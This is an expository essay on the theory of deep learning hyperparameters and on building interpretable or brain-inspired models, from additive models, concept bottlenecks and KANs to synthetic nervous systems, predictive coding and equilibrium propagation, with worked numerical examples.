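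For each depth, Wu and colleagues tried up to 80 learning rates and recorded the one with the lowest training loss after one pass through the data. Their theory predicts that this rate scales as depth to the power −1.5, and the fitted exponents for nine combinations of architecture and dataset ranged from −1.18 to −1.57. For the network with an exponent of −1.18, quadrupling the depth would divide the learning rate by about 5 according to the fit and by 8 according to the theory. The theory applies to very deep networks, so the fit is probably the better guide within the range of depths they tested. Even so, using the theoretical rule to transfer a rate from one depth to others reduced the typical error from a factor of about 2.1 to 1.14.

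The two approaches work well together because only the quantities that theory doesn't yet predict need to be fitted. For example, Dey and colleagues used theory to scale the learning rate with width and depth, and a fitted law to choose the batch size from the total computation.

### Objections, and the settings that may remain

Researchers have tried for decades to find a theory of deep learning without success, which is one of several reasons to doubt that such a theory will succeed. Simon and colleagues answer that large networks became successful only recently, that experiments on them are quick and easy to measure, and that other sciences also took decades to develop. These points make the lack of a theory less discouraging, but they aren't evidence that one exists.

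Proponents of this view have a better answer to the objection that language models are too complicated, which is that partial theories can be useful long before anyone understands a whole model. For example, μP already helps developers choose learning rates for networks whose computations nobody can fully explain. Some critics say the field needs a theory of data instead, and proponents reply that it needs both. Such a theory is missing from the current rules, which developers can use to rescale η₀ but not to calculate it from the data.

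Another objection is that AI will understand itself before people understand it. Simon and colleagues expect people working with AI to make the main advances. They add that people will need a theory they can understand in order to oversee AI systems, even if AI does most of the research.

It is an open question whether theory can eliminate every hyperparameter. Many theorists assume that a finite network approximates an infinite one, much as a weather simulation divides continuous air into cells. If so, there is no ideal width or depth to search for, and developers should make the network as large as their budget allows. *Tensor Programs V* reports an experiment that fits this view. Language models with widths from 256 to 32,768 were trained with the same settings, and the wider ones did at least as well as the narrower ones almost throughout training, though there was only one run per width.

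The learning rate is harder to eliminate. If finite networks are only approximations, smaller steps should give better results when computing time is unlimited. But larger steps also limit the sharpness, or curvature, of the loss, which sometimes helps a network perform better on new data. Developers could instead take tiny steps and add a curvature penalty, but they would then have to choose the penalty's strength. The batch size may be impossible to eliminate because it depends on how much a developer will pay to finish sooner, which no theory of training can determine.

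## The case for models built to be interpretable

Engineers can restrict a model's form before training so that people can follow how it reaches its answers. Rudin (2018) argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that courts, hospitals and lenders should use such models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones afterwards.

### Rudin's argument

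Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that imitates the opaque one. If it matched the original in every case, people could use it instead, so an explanation that people need alongside the original must be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong about one decision in ten, and a person affected by a decision can't tell whether it is one of those. This argument is weaker against circuit research, because a description of a mechanism can be correct without being able to replace the network.

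An explanation can also match a model's outputs but misdescribe how the model produces them. COMPAS is a proprietary score that US courts use to judge how likely someone is to be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores, with race as an input, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so the simple model could have used race to match the scores even if COMPAS never did.

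COMPAS also needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If staff mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). Rudin compares it with a model that predicts an arrest within two years for anyone who meets one of three conditions:

- a man aged 18 to 20
- a person aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- a person with more than three prior offences

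On data from Broward County, Florida, the two had similar rates of true and false positives. A program called CORELS found the three rules by minimising the share of wrong predictions plus λ times the number of rules. With λ = 0.01, a rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be included. This kind of search is very hard in the worst case, but here it took less than a minute.

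The comparison is a good argument against secret scores but weak evidence about neural networks, because experts designed COMPAS by hand. Rudin says it would probably count as interpretable if its owner published it. More broadly, Rudin claims that simple and complex models often perform about equally well on tables whose columns already mean something, such as age or income. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Being able to read the models helped more, because the team could find and correct errors in the data.

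### Additive models

A generalised additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

prediction = baseline + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + g₃(x₃)

Suppose such a model predicts the monthly rent of a flat, with a baseline of €900.

| Input | Value | Height of its curve |
|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 60 m² | +€150 |
| Distance to a station | 2 km | −€80 |
| Age of building | 30 years | −€40 |

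The predicted rent is 900 + 150 − 80 − 40 = €930. If a station opens nearby and the distance curve reads +€20 at the new distance, the prediction rises by €100, whatever the flat's size or age. Anyone can check this from three graphs. But the graphs don't show why rents follow these curves, or what would happen to the actual rent if someone changed an input. *FlagGAM* (2026), which presents an additive model made of readable rules, warns that such rules may reflect bias or measurement errors and that users shouldn't treat them as causal.

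The main new setting is how smooth the curves should be. The model stores each curve's height at a series of points, called knots, and joins them up. A common penalty squares left − 2 × middle + right for every three neighbouring heights. Heights of 0, 10 and 20 lie on a straight line and give a penalty of 0, while 0, 30 and 20 give (0 − 60 + 20)² = 1,600. Too little weight on the penalty lets the curves follow noise, and too much makes them almost straight. Statisticians have standard methods for choosing this weight from the data, so it adds less trial and error than most neural network settings.

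Additive models miss interactions, where the effect of one input depends on another. Suppose a fifth-floor flat rents for €100 more than a ground-floor flat if the building has a lift and €100 less if it doesn't, while a lift makes no difference to ground-floor rents. With equal numbers of all four kinds of flat, the best additive model adds €50 for a lift, subtracts €50 for no lift and makes no adjustment for the floor, so it is wrong by €50 for every flat.

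Designers can add a surface for each pair of inputs, but 20 inputs make 190 pairs, and the surfaces are often too irregular to interpret or check against expert knowledge (Koike, 2026, *BAM*). When Koike restricted each surface to a simple hill-like shape, the model was about as accurate as standard additive models on six benchmarks and nearly as accurate as models with unrestricted surfaces. Adding pairs is not always enough, because additive models lose accuracy on data dominated by interactions among many inputs (*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures*, 2026).

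Interpretable models such as generalised additive models do well on ordinary tables of data. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed 143 papers that tried both kinds of model on the same data, covering 430 data sets. The papers favoured neural networks on 27% of the data sets and additive models on 19%, found them equal on 9%, and reached no clear verdict on the rest. The reported scores didn't consistently favour either kind. However, most of the networks were tiny. Where the papers gave enough detail, the median network had 21 parameters, not counting its input layer, and the median data set had 1,400 rows and seven inputs.

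Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, comparing their additive model with about 30 other methods on 300 tables. The rivals included recent neural networks and strong tree-based programs, and the additive model ranked in the top third. On 40 of the tables, they also removed a connected region of the data from training and tested the model there. It lost less accuracy than LightGBM, a leading tree-based method. These results are good support for Rudin's claim about tables, but the model included a surface for every pair of inputs. A version with only single-input curves did worse, so some of the accuracy depended on making the model harder to read.

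### Concept bottlenecks

A pixel has no useful meaning by itself, so a curve for each pixel would explain little. A concept bottleneck model first predicts human-named concepts from the input, then predicts the answer from those concepts alone. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) represents these two steps as separate functions.

Suppose a bank's model reads digits through three concepts. It scores 9 as 3 × loop + stem, and 7 as 2 × bar + stem. A smudge on a cheque makes a 7 look as if it has a closed loop, and a clerk corrects the mistake.

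| | Model's prediction | After the clerk's correction |
|---|---|---|
| Closed loop | 0.9 | 0 |
| Bar across the top | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Slanting stem | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Score for 9 | 3.4 | 0.7 |
| Score for 7 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

The clerk changed one concept, and the answer changed from 9 to 7 without any retraining. The step from concepts to answer is readable, but an ordinary neural network usually derives the concepts from the pixels. The designers also have to choose the concepts, label the training images with them, and decide how heavily to weight correct concepts against correct answers.

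The main objection is leakage, where the concept scores contain information beyond the concepts they are named for. The model might give "closed loop" a score of 0.91 for every 8 and 0.93 for every 9. A person would read both as "there is a loop", but the second step could use the difference to tell the digits apart. In an example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), a model identifies men partly from a basketball team's name, which it encodes in the concept "young".

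*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) points out that when a concept leaks, its score is no longer the probability that the concept is present. Corrections also become less reliable, because someone who changes the score changes the hidden information with it. Ordinary tests don't reveal the problem, since leakage often makes the answers more accurate.

Researchers can detect leakage by shuffling the concept labels among the training images and retraining the model. The shuffled labels contain no information about the answer, so a model that still answers well must be getting that information another way. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) used this test and one other, and found no leakage in its own design but strong leakage in an earlier design that used continuous concept scores.

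Low leakage doesn't guarantee a readable model. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage as how much more the predicted concepts reveal about the answer than the true concepts do, using one training run per design. The basic design scored 0.052, and two more elaborate ones scored 0.098 and 0.108. A fourth scored 0.002, but it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so the concepts don't explain the answer.

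Designers can reduce leakage by rounding each concept to yes or no, as *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes. This makes an incomplete list of concepts a bigger problem, because the concept values can no longer carry the information missing from the list. Some designs therefore let information bypass the concepts. According to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), removing this bypass can substantially reduce accuracy. The concept list is thus a setting that matters far more than the smoothness of a curve, and designers can't fit it automatically without giving up some control over what the concepts mean.

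### Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

In an ordinary network, each connection multiplies its signal by a weight. In a Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN), each connection applies its own learned curve, and the neurons just add the results. A KAN resembles several additive models stacked on top of each other, so it can represent interactions. For example, it can multiply two positive numbers x and y with three curves:

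x × y = exp(log x + log y)

If x = 2 and y = 3, the first two curves give 0.69 and 1.10, the neuron adds them to get 1.79, and the last curve turns this into 6.

*KANLib* (2026), a paper on a software library for these networks, says each curve is usually a fixed function plus a spline, which is a chain of short polynomial pieces. After training, a program can compare each spline with familiar functions such as sin or exp and replace it with one that fits. If every replacement works, the whole network can be written as a formula.

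A good fit doesn't prove that the formula is right. Between −0.3 and 0.3, sin x and x differ by at most 1.5%, so data from that range could hardly distinguish them, but at x = 3, sin x is only 0.14. The network may also still contain many curves. In one network in *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025), typically 61 of 448 connections stayed active, while in a much smaller one 26 of 30 did. A reader can plot any of these curves, but has to follow sums of curves through further curves to understand the output. This is harder than reading an additive model, where each curve affects the prediction directly.

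The main new setting is the grid size, which is the number of pieces in each spline. A coarse grid misses detail, while a fine one has more coefficients to train and can fit noise. Developers can start with a coarse grid and transfer the learned curves to a finer one during training, but then they have to decide when to switch. Signals inside the network can also drift outside the grid's range, so the software has to adjust the range as training proceeds.

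### Language models with named concepts

Rudin's evidence from tabular data doesn't carry over to language. A column called "age" means the same thing in every row, but the twelfth word of a document can be any word, and its effect depends on the words around it. Rudin also accepts that deep learning has major advantages in computer vision. Someone would have to build a readable language model to show that one can compete.

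*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) added a layer of concept neurons to a language model. The neurons detected concepts almost as accurately as a version of Llama 3 8B trained for that task. The most ambitious attempt so far is Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs, which Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe. They first built a library of over 33,000 concepts and labelled passages throughout the training text with them. Just before the final layer, the model rewrites its activations as a sum of named concepts, unnamed concepts and a remainder. The final layer is linear, so the score of each possible next token divides exactly:

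score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

If the word "goal" scores 5, with 3 from named concepts such as football, 1.5 from unnamed concepts and 0.5 from the remainder, then concepts account for 90% of the score. In Steerling-8B, this share averaged 87.6% before instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to answer requests. But the share includes unnamed concepts, which outnumber named ones three to one in the model, so it can be high even when named concepts contribute little. In the example, it would still be 90% if named concepts contributed 0.5 and unnamed ones 4.

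The names can also be wrong even though the division is exact. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender, where the sum would still be correct but the name would be incomplete. They don't claim that people can understand the whole model. The many layers that calculate the strength of each concept remain as opaque as in any other language model.

The benchmark results compare Steerling-8B with open models of similar size. The averages cover seven tests before instruction tuning and a partly different set of six after it.

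| Model | Average before instruction tuning | Average after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 7B | 60.4 | not given |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Steerling-8B is about 11% below the average of the other models before instruction tuning and 26% below it afterwards. The others used 2 to 16 times as much computing power for training, which may explain part of the gap. The other models all date from 2025 or earlier, so Steerling-8B is a long way behind the best current models.

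To isolate the effect of the concepts, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without them. They report that adding concepts causes a small, fixed shift in how the loss falls with computing power, instead of a penalty that grows with scale. This is encouraging, but the researchers acknowledge that the concept parts handicap the smallest models, which makes the improvement with scale look steeper than it probably is. These parts made up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest models and only 4% in Steerling-8B.

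The design also needed more tuning. The team had to choose how many unnamed concepts to include, how often to drop the remainder during training, when to replace correct concept labels with the model's own predictions, and how much weight to give three additional losses. It tested such choices on models with about a billion parameters, but the full run had problems that the small tests had not revealed. Late in training, the named and unnamed concepts began to encode overlapping information. Steerling-8B also learns by filling in hidden words. One schedule for hiding them had looked slightly better in small tests, but in the full run it reduced the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by about a quarter from its peak. A further stage of training, with a different schedule and new data, raised that score from 29.8% to 46.4%.

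Users can strengthen a concept to change what the model writes. The team scored the resulting text from 0 to 2, based on how clearly it expressed the concept and how well it read. Strengthening concepts scored 1.15 after the further training. Describing the concept in the prompt had scored 1.16 even before that training, so the special design had no clear advantage over prompting for this purpose.

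Other designers build in sparse features without choosing in advance what each one represents, or train transformers in which most weights are zero. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) make a language model pass its activations through a few active features before each MLP. Later layers can use only what these features carry, so the model must use them, whereas a sparse autoencoder trained afterwards may find features that the model does not use. Training the 1.3-billion-parameter model takes an estimated 8 to 14 times as much compute as training an ordinary model of similar ability. The method needs no concept list, but people still have to work out what each feature means after training.

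## The case for models built like nervous systems

Another way to restrict a model's form is to borrow features of nervous systems, and researchers have done this in three ways. Some give artificial neurons the limits of real ones, such as firing rates that can't fall below zero, and argue that these limits make single neurons interpretable. Some roboticists copy the wiring of an animal's circuit and calculate the strength of its connections. Others keep an ordinary network but replace backpropagation with a learning rule that a brain could plausibly use. Copied circuits and limits on neurons could both make a model easier to interpret, but there is much less reason to expect this of a new learning rule.

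### Non-negative firing and limited energy

Brains contain far more biological detail than artificial networks, but *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (Whittington and Dorrell, 2026) argues that only a few details strongly influence what each neuron represents. The two it emphasizes most are that neurons can't fire at a negative rate and that firing uses energy.

These details matter because they remove a freedom that a linear network otherwise has. Suppose two neurons have to store two factors, s₁ and s₂, such as the size and brightness of an object. The readable code gives each factor its own neuron. But the neurons could instead store:

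(s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₂ − s₁)/√2

This is the readable code rotated by 45°. It contains the same information, and the next layer can undo the rotation by adjusting its weights. The total squared activity is also the same. For example, if s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 0, it is 1 + 0 in the readable code and ½ + ½ in the rotated one. The task therefore does not favor the readable code.

Now suppose that activity can't be negative, and that the two factors vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The readable code needs no change. In the rotated code, (s₂ − s₁)/√2 ranges from −0.71 to 0.71, so the neuron carrying this signal needs a constant baseline of 0.71 (1/√2) to stay non-negative. A neuron's mean squared activity is its variance plus the square of its average. Adding this up for both neurons gives these totals.

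| Code | Variance | Squared averages | Mean squared activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron per factor | 1/6 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Rotated by 45° and shifted | 1/6 | 1 | 7/6 |

Rotation leaves the variance unchanged, so all the extra energy use comes from the baseline. A network constrained to use little energy will therefore represent each factor with its own neuron.

Whittington and Dorrell argue that biology also removes the other freedoms that make weights hard to read. Neurons use energy, which limits how much they can be rescaled. Long connections use more resources than short ones, so similar neurons tend to sit close together and their order is no longer arbitrary.

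### When neurons mix factors anyway

Whether the readable code uses less energy depends on the inputs. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact condition for a linear network that must reconstruct its inputs perfectly from non-negative activities, using as little energy as possible.

Suppose two uncorrelated factors, s₁ and s₂, each range from −1 to 1 with an average of 0. A neuron that mixes them, with activity s₁ + s₂ + b, needs a baseline b large enough to keep its activity from going negative when s₁ + s₂ is at its lowest. Two neurons that encode one factor each need a baseline of 1 each. The total variance is the same in both cases, so the option with the smaller sum of squared baselines uses less energy.

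- If the data fill a square, both factors can be −1 at once. The mixed neuron needs a baseline of 2, which costs 4, while separate neurons cost 1 + 1 = 2.
- If the data fill a diamond with corners at −1 and 1 on each axis, s₁ + s₂ never falls below −1. The mixed neuron needs a baseline of only 1, which costs 1, so mixing is cheaper.

To check the general condition for these factors, we draw a circle of radius 1 around the average and stretch a rubber band around all the data points. The best code uses separate neurons if the band encloses the circle, which it does for the square but not for the diamond. If the factors are correlated or have unequal ranges, we use an ellipse instead. Whittington and Dorrell call this property of the inputs "square-ness".

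So even when the factors are strongly correlated, separate neurons are still best as long as every combination of extreme values sometimes occurs. Rare extreme cases therefore matter more than common ones. Dorrell and colleagues built a dataset in which removing a single point changed the best code from separate neurons to mixed ones.

They also tested whether the same pattern holds in nonlinear networks, which the theorem doesn't cover. In one experiment, each image had a single lit pixel, and the network had to report which of nine regions the pixel was in and which of nine positions it occupied within that region. The hidden neurons specialised in either region or position when activity was non-negative and both activity and weights were penalised, but not without these constraints. When they removed corner combinations from the training data, neurons began responding to both region and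 position. Removing the combinations along a diagonal changed the data more drastically but didn't have this effect.

Ordinary networks already have something like these constraints. ReLU keeps activations non-negative, and weight decay penalises large weights. But in the linear theory, the energy penalty on activity makes neurons specialise, and the strength of the weight penalty has no effect on whether they do. This suggests that a designer who wants readable neurons should penalise activity, though in a nonlinear network the strength of that penalty is another setting to choose.

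A bigger gap is that the theorem assumes more neurons than factors. Superposition occurs when a network represents more factors than it has neurons, so the theorem gives no reason to think these constraints would prevent it in a language model.

The constraints may also influence which method a network uses to solve a task. Whittington and Dorrell discuss an example with four points at the corners of a square, where opposite corners have the same label. A third coordinate also separates the two labels, by a gap of size Δ. If Δ is large, a trained network uses the third coordinate and needs only two hidden neurons. If Δ is small, it uses four neurons instead, one per point. Earlier researchers attributed this to which solution the network learns faster, but Whittington and Dorrell show that a difference in energy use would have the same effect. In either case, one can tell which method the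 network uses by looking at its individual neurons.

They apply the same reasoning to brains. Grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves around, shift their pattern towards rewards in some experiments but not in others. Dorrell and colleagues attribute the difference to whether rewards could occur throughout the animal's range of positions. This is an attractive way to reconcile results that had seemed to conflict, but Whittington and Dorrell accept that their wider thesis is "a long way from substantiated". Most of their evidence comes from brain areas involved in navigation and planning. They note that in vision, researchers often don't know what task the brain is solving.

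### Circuits with calculated connections

A synthetic nervous system is a simulated network modelled on part of an animal's nervous system, usually built to control a robot. *A Functional Subnetwork Approach to Designing Synthetic Nervous Systems* (Szczecinski, Hunt and Quinn, 2017) shows how to calculate its parameters. The method builds the network from small groups of neurons, called functional subnetworks, that each perform one operation, such as addition.

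Each neuron has an activity U, which is its voltage above its resting level. With one incoming connection, or synapse, the activity changes as follows:

C × (rate of change of U) = −U + G × (ΔE − U)

C determines how slowly the neuron responds. The term −U is a leak that pulls the neuron back to rest. The synapse pulls U towards a fixed voltage ΔE, with a strength G that depends on the activity of the sending neuron:

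G = g × U(sender)/R

R is the top of the neurons' working range, and g is the synapse's conductance when the sender is fully active, measured relative to the leak. When the neuron settles, its rate of change is zero, so:

U = G × ΔE/(1 + G)

Suppose we want the neuron to copy the sender's activity. We require U = R when the sender is at R, which makes G equal to g:

R = g × ΔE/(1 + g), so g = R/(ΔE − R)

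Szczecinski and colleagues use a range of 20 mV and a ΔE of 194 mV, based on the voltage towards which calcium currents drive a neuron. This gives g = 20/174, or about 0.115. They report this as 115 nanosiemens, with a leak conductance of 1,000 nanosiemens.

The copy is exact at 0 and 20 mV but slightly too high in between. With a 10 mV input, G is 0.057 and the output is 0.057 × 194/1.057, or about 10.5 mV. A high ΔE keeps this error small. If ΔE were only 40 mV, g would have to be 1, and the same input would give 13.3 mV.

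The other operations combine synapses of different kinds.

| Operation | How the subnetwork performs it |
|---|---|
| Addition | Two synapses excite the same neuron |
| Subtraction | One synapse excites the neuron and another inhibits it |
| Division | One synapse excites the neuron, while another pulls it towards its resting level and so makes it less sensitive |
| Multiplication | Two inhibitory synapses in a row combine, because a × b = a ÷ (1 ÷ b) |
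| Differentiation | A fast and a slow neuron receive the same signal, and a subtraction subnetwork finds the difference |
| Integration | Two neurons inhibit each other just strongly enough to hold their activity instead of returning to rest |

Some of these are rough approximations. For subtraction, Szczecinski and colleagues choose an inhibitory synapse with a ΔE of −40 mV and a conductance of 0.558, so that two full inputs cancel exactly. But such a strong synapse makes the neuron less sensitive. With inputs of 20 and 10 mV, the formula gives about 8 mV instead of 10. Szczecinski and colleagues acknowledge this inaccuracy and point out that real neural circuits probably don't calculate perfectly either.

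They used the method for MantisBot, a robot with 28 degrees of freedom built as a 13.3-to-1 model of a praying mantis (Szczecinski, Chrzanowski and colleagues, *MantisBot*). The network for a leg joint takes three commands: the direction of travel, the stride length and the load the leg should bear. A rhythm generator produces the basic stepping motion, and multiplication subnetworks scale it to the right range. A subtraction subnetwork compares the actual load with the intended one, and an integration subnetwork uses the difference to adjust the leg's movement over time. A differentiation subnetwork calculates the joint's speed, which helps keep the rhythm synchronized with the leg.

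This controller is easier to interpret than a trained network because its designers chose the purpose of every part in advance. They still have to choose the gains and response times, but they need little trial and error because they can base these values on the robot's mechanics. For example, the gain of one subtraction subnetwork determines how stiffly the joint holds its position, and too high a value can make the robot unstable.

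### Why the calculation needs a known circuit

The formulas give the strength of a connection only after someone has decided what that connection is for. Szczecinski and colleagues start with a network layout, taken from neurobiology or a hypothesis, and then identify the operation each part performs. For leg control, they can draw on decades of research into insects. Nobody has a similar layout for recognising a cat or continuing a sentence, so the formulas can't be applied to those tasks.

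Even a well-studied circuit can have many unknown parameters. *Development and Training of a Neural Controller for Hind Leg Walking* (Hunt, Szczecinski and Quinn, 2017) describes a controller for a dog-like robot, with wiring based on a published model of how mammals walk. The network for each leg had 82 neurons with 12 parameters each and 134 synapses with 4 each, for a total of 1,520 parameters. Simple rules set most of them, but about 90 per leg remained. The researchers tuned these in four stages, largely with a genetic algorithm, which tries many combinations of values, discards the worst and recombines the rest. One stage started with 1,500 combinations. The hind legs then walked on a treadmill at about 1 metre per second, with a counterweight supporting part of the robot.

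In *A Bioinspired Synthetic Nervous System Controller for Pick-and-Place Manipulation*, Li, Sukhnandan and colleagues (2023) go further and train the subnetworks. They argue that the analytical method becomes difficult for complex controllers because it requires a solvable equation for each part. Their controller, loosely based on the feeding circuits of a sea slug, directs a robot to pick up a small block and move it. Eight command neurons represent stages of the task, such as lifting the object, and activate four neurons that represent basic movements, such as opening the gripper. The designers decide what each part should do, and gradient-based training then sets the connection strengths.

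The controller moved from simulation to the real robot without further tuning. This is encouraging, but the task was very simple. The block's position and destination were given in advance, and a person pressed a button to signal that the gripper had made contact. The design shows that a trained controller can be readable when people already know how to divide up the task.

Copied circuits are arguably more useful for learning about animals. In *Investigating the role of low level reinforcement reflex loops in insect locomotion*, Goldsmith, Quinn and Szczecinski (2021) connected a robotic leg to a simulated stick-insect circuit. They took part of the wiring from anatomical studies and filled the gaps with informed guesses. A resting stick insect resists when something bends its leg, but an active one lets the movement continue. Biologists had suggested that the insect switches between these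 reflexes by suppressing some of the signals from its joint sensors. When the researchers suppressed the corresponding signals in their network, the robot's reflex reversed too. This supports the biologists' explanation, although a different circuit might produce the same reversal.

### Predictive coding

A local learning rule changes each connection using only signals available at that connection. In backpropagation, by contrast, the change to an early weight depends on information from every later layer. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (Innocenti, 2025) gives this as a main reason many researchers doubt that brains use backpropagation. This dependence also requires a computer to store the results of the forward pass and work through the layers in order.

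In predictive coding, each layer's activity produces a prediction of the next layer's activity. Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026), in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, define the energy of such a network as half the sum of its squared prediction errors:

E = ½‖h₁ − f₁(x)‖² + ½‖h₂ − f₂(h₁)‖² + …

Here x is the input, hₖ is the activity of layer k, and fₖ is the prediction of that activity from the layer below. An ordinary network sets each activity equal to its prediction, so its energy is always zero. A predictive coding network lets the two differ during training.

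Take a network with one input, one hidden neuron and one output. Both weights are 1, there is no nonlinear step, the input is 1 and the correct output is 3. The standard algorithm works as follows:

1. The input passes forward. The hidden activity and the output are both 1, and there are no prediction errors.
2. The algorithm fixes the output at its correct value, 3. The prediction is still 1, so there is an error of 2 at the output.
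3. The hidden activity h changes to reduce the energy, which is now ½(h − 1)² + ½(3 − h)². This is lowest at h = 2, which leaves an error of 1 at the hidden neuron and 1 at the output.
4. Each weight changes in proportion to the error at its upper end times the activity at its lower end. This is 1 × 1 = 1 for the first weight and 1 × 2 = 2 for the second.

Information about the correct answer reaches the hidden neuron when its neighbour's error changes its activity, without a separately calculated gradient. In a deeper network, the same process spreads errors down one layer at a time. The resulting weight changes differ from those of backpropagation, which would change both weights in proportion to 2, because fixing the output at the correct answer moves the activities a long way before the weights change.

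### Equilibrium propagation

Equilibrium propagation avoids this problem by disturbing the network only slightly. It applies to any system that settles into a state of minimum energy, including physical ones such as networks of resistors. Training compares two settled states:

1. In the free phase, the system receives an input x and settles into the state h⁰ that minimises its energy E(θ, x, h), where θ stands for the weights.
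2. In the nudged phase, a small extra force pulls the output towards the correct answer y. The system now minimises F = E + βC(h, y), where C is the cost of a wrong output and β is a small number. It settles into a slightly different state, hᵝ.

The slope of the cost with respect to the weights is then approximately:

∇C ≈ (1/β) × [∂F/∂θ in state hᵝ − ∂F/∂θ in state h⁰]

Let F* be the lowest value of F for given weights and a given β. The formula works because, at this minimum, small changes in the state h leave F unchanged to a first approximation. F* therefore changes with β at the rate C, and with the weights at the rate ∂F/∂θ. Differentiating F* with respect to β and the weights gives the same result in either order, so the slope of C with respect to the weights equals the rate at which ∂F/∂θ changes with β. The formula estimates that rate by comparing ∂F/∂θ at β = 0 with its value at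 a small nonzero β.

The rule is also local in many of these systems. Suppose the energy contains the term −w × a × b for a connection of weight w between neurons with activities a and b. Its derivative with respect to w is −a × b, so the update depends only on how the product of the two activities differs between the two phases. If the product is 0.200 in the free phase and 0.218 in the nudged phase with β = 0.1, the estimated slope is (0.200 − 0.218) / 0.1 = −0.18, so training strengthens the connection.

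Kerjan and colleagues apply the method to predictive coding networks. These networks have no prediction errors in the free phase, so the h⁰ term is zero and only the nudged state is needed. The estimates for the small network above, using half the squared error as the cost function, are as follows.

| Method | Slope for first weight | Slope for second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation (exact) | −2 | −2 |
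| Nudge with β = 0.1 | −1.67 | −1.94 |
| Nudge with β = 0.01 | −1.96 | −2.00 |
| Difference between β = 0.1 and β = −0.1 | −2.08 | −1.91 |

A smaller nudge gives a better estimate but produces smaller differences, which limited numerical precision or physical noise could hide. The centred scheme, in the last row, also uses a nudge away from the correct answer. Its error shrinks with the square of β, so halving a small β cuts the error to about a quarter. But it needs two nudged states instead of one, which makes it harder to defend as a theory of the brain.

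Kerjan and colleagues also compare nudging with a milder version of fixing the output, which moves the output only part of the way to the correct answer. This milder method has no explicit cost function, and its updates don't generally follow the gradient of any cost function, even for very small disturbances.

Local learning adds hyperparameters. Besides the usual settings, such as learning rate and batch size, Kerjan and colleagues had to choose how to disturb the output, the sign and size of β, and how many steps to give the network to settle. They tuned the usual settings first and the new ones afterwards, which is reasonable because nudging gives the same gradients as backpropagation when β is very small. They have scaled the method to full-size photographs, but Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, find that the largest networks still rely on backpropagation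 or close relatives of it.

There is little reason to expect local learning to make networks easier to interpret. Once trained, a predictive coding network of this kind processes an input exactly as an ordinary network does, with the same sort of weights. Whittington and Dorrell guess, with some reluctance, that the brain's learning rules affect how it solves a task less than non-negativity and the need to save energy do. The main attraction of equilibrium propagation is energy-efficient hardware, because a physical system could do the settling by itself. Kerjan and colleagues, who simulated predictive coding networks on ordinary chips, say it is unclear whether a physical system could do the same for those networks.

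### Whether brains are themselves opaque

Whether brain-like models will be interpretable depends partly on whether brains are. Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein argue in *Direct-fit to nature* (2020) that the brain is itself an opaque, overparameterised model. They estimate that a cubic millimetre of cortex contains about 50,000 neurons with some 6,000 adjustable synapses each, or 300 million parameters, and that the whole brain has over 100 trillion synapses.

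Hasson and colleagues think brains and artificial networks both learn by "direct fit", adjusting huge numbers of connections until their behaviour works, without discovering simple rules behind the data. This usually fails outside the range of past experience, but rich enough experience leaves few situations outside that range. They compare the process to evolution, which produces well-adapted animals without understanding anything. They also suspect that when neuroscientists find simple, readable factors in the brain, the simplicity often comes from the experiment. A researcher who varies only two things can find neurons that respond to them, but may learn little about how the same neurons behave in ordinary life.

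Hasson and colleagues give the example of an artificial face-recognition network with 140 million parameters, trained on 200 million images of 8 million people. It recognises new faces extremely well, while people are mainly good at recognising the roughly 5,000 faces they know. Hasson and colleagues predict that the same network would perform more like a person if it were trained on only about 5,000 people. If they are right, much of the apparent difference between brains and networks comes from differences in experience.

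Mitra (2021) accepts in *Fitting Elephants* that brains have an enormous number of parameters, but argues that deep networks succeed by fitting enormous datasets exactly, which brains can't do because they get far less data. People need far less practice than artificial networks to become good at a video game, and many animals have instincts that require little or no training. Mitra attributes these abilities to the brain's large-scale wiring, which is largely inherited and differs between species. The visual system, for example, recognises objects in five or six stages with strong feedback between them, whereas artificial networks often use dozens or hundreds of layers that pass signals in one direction.

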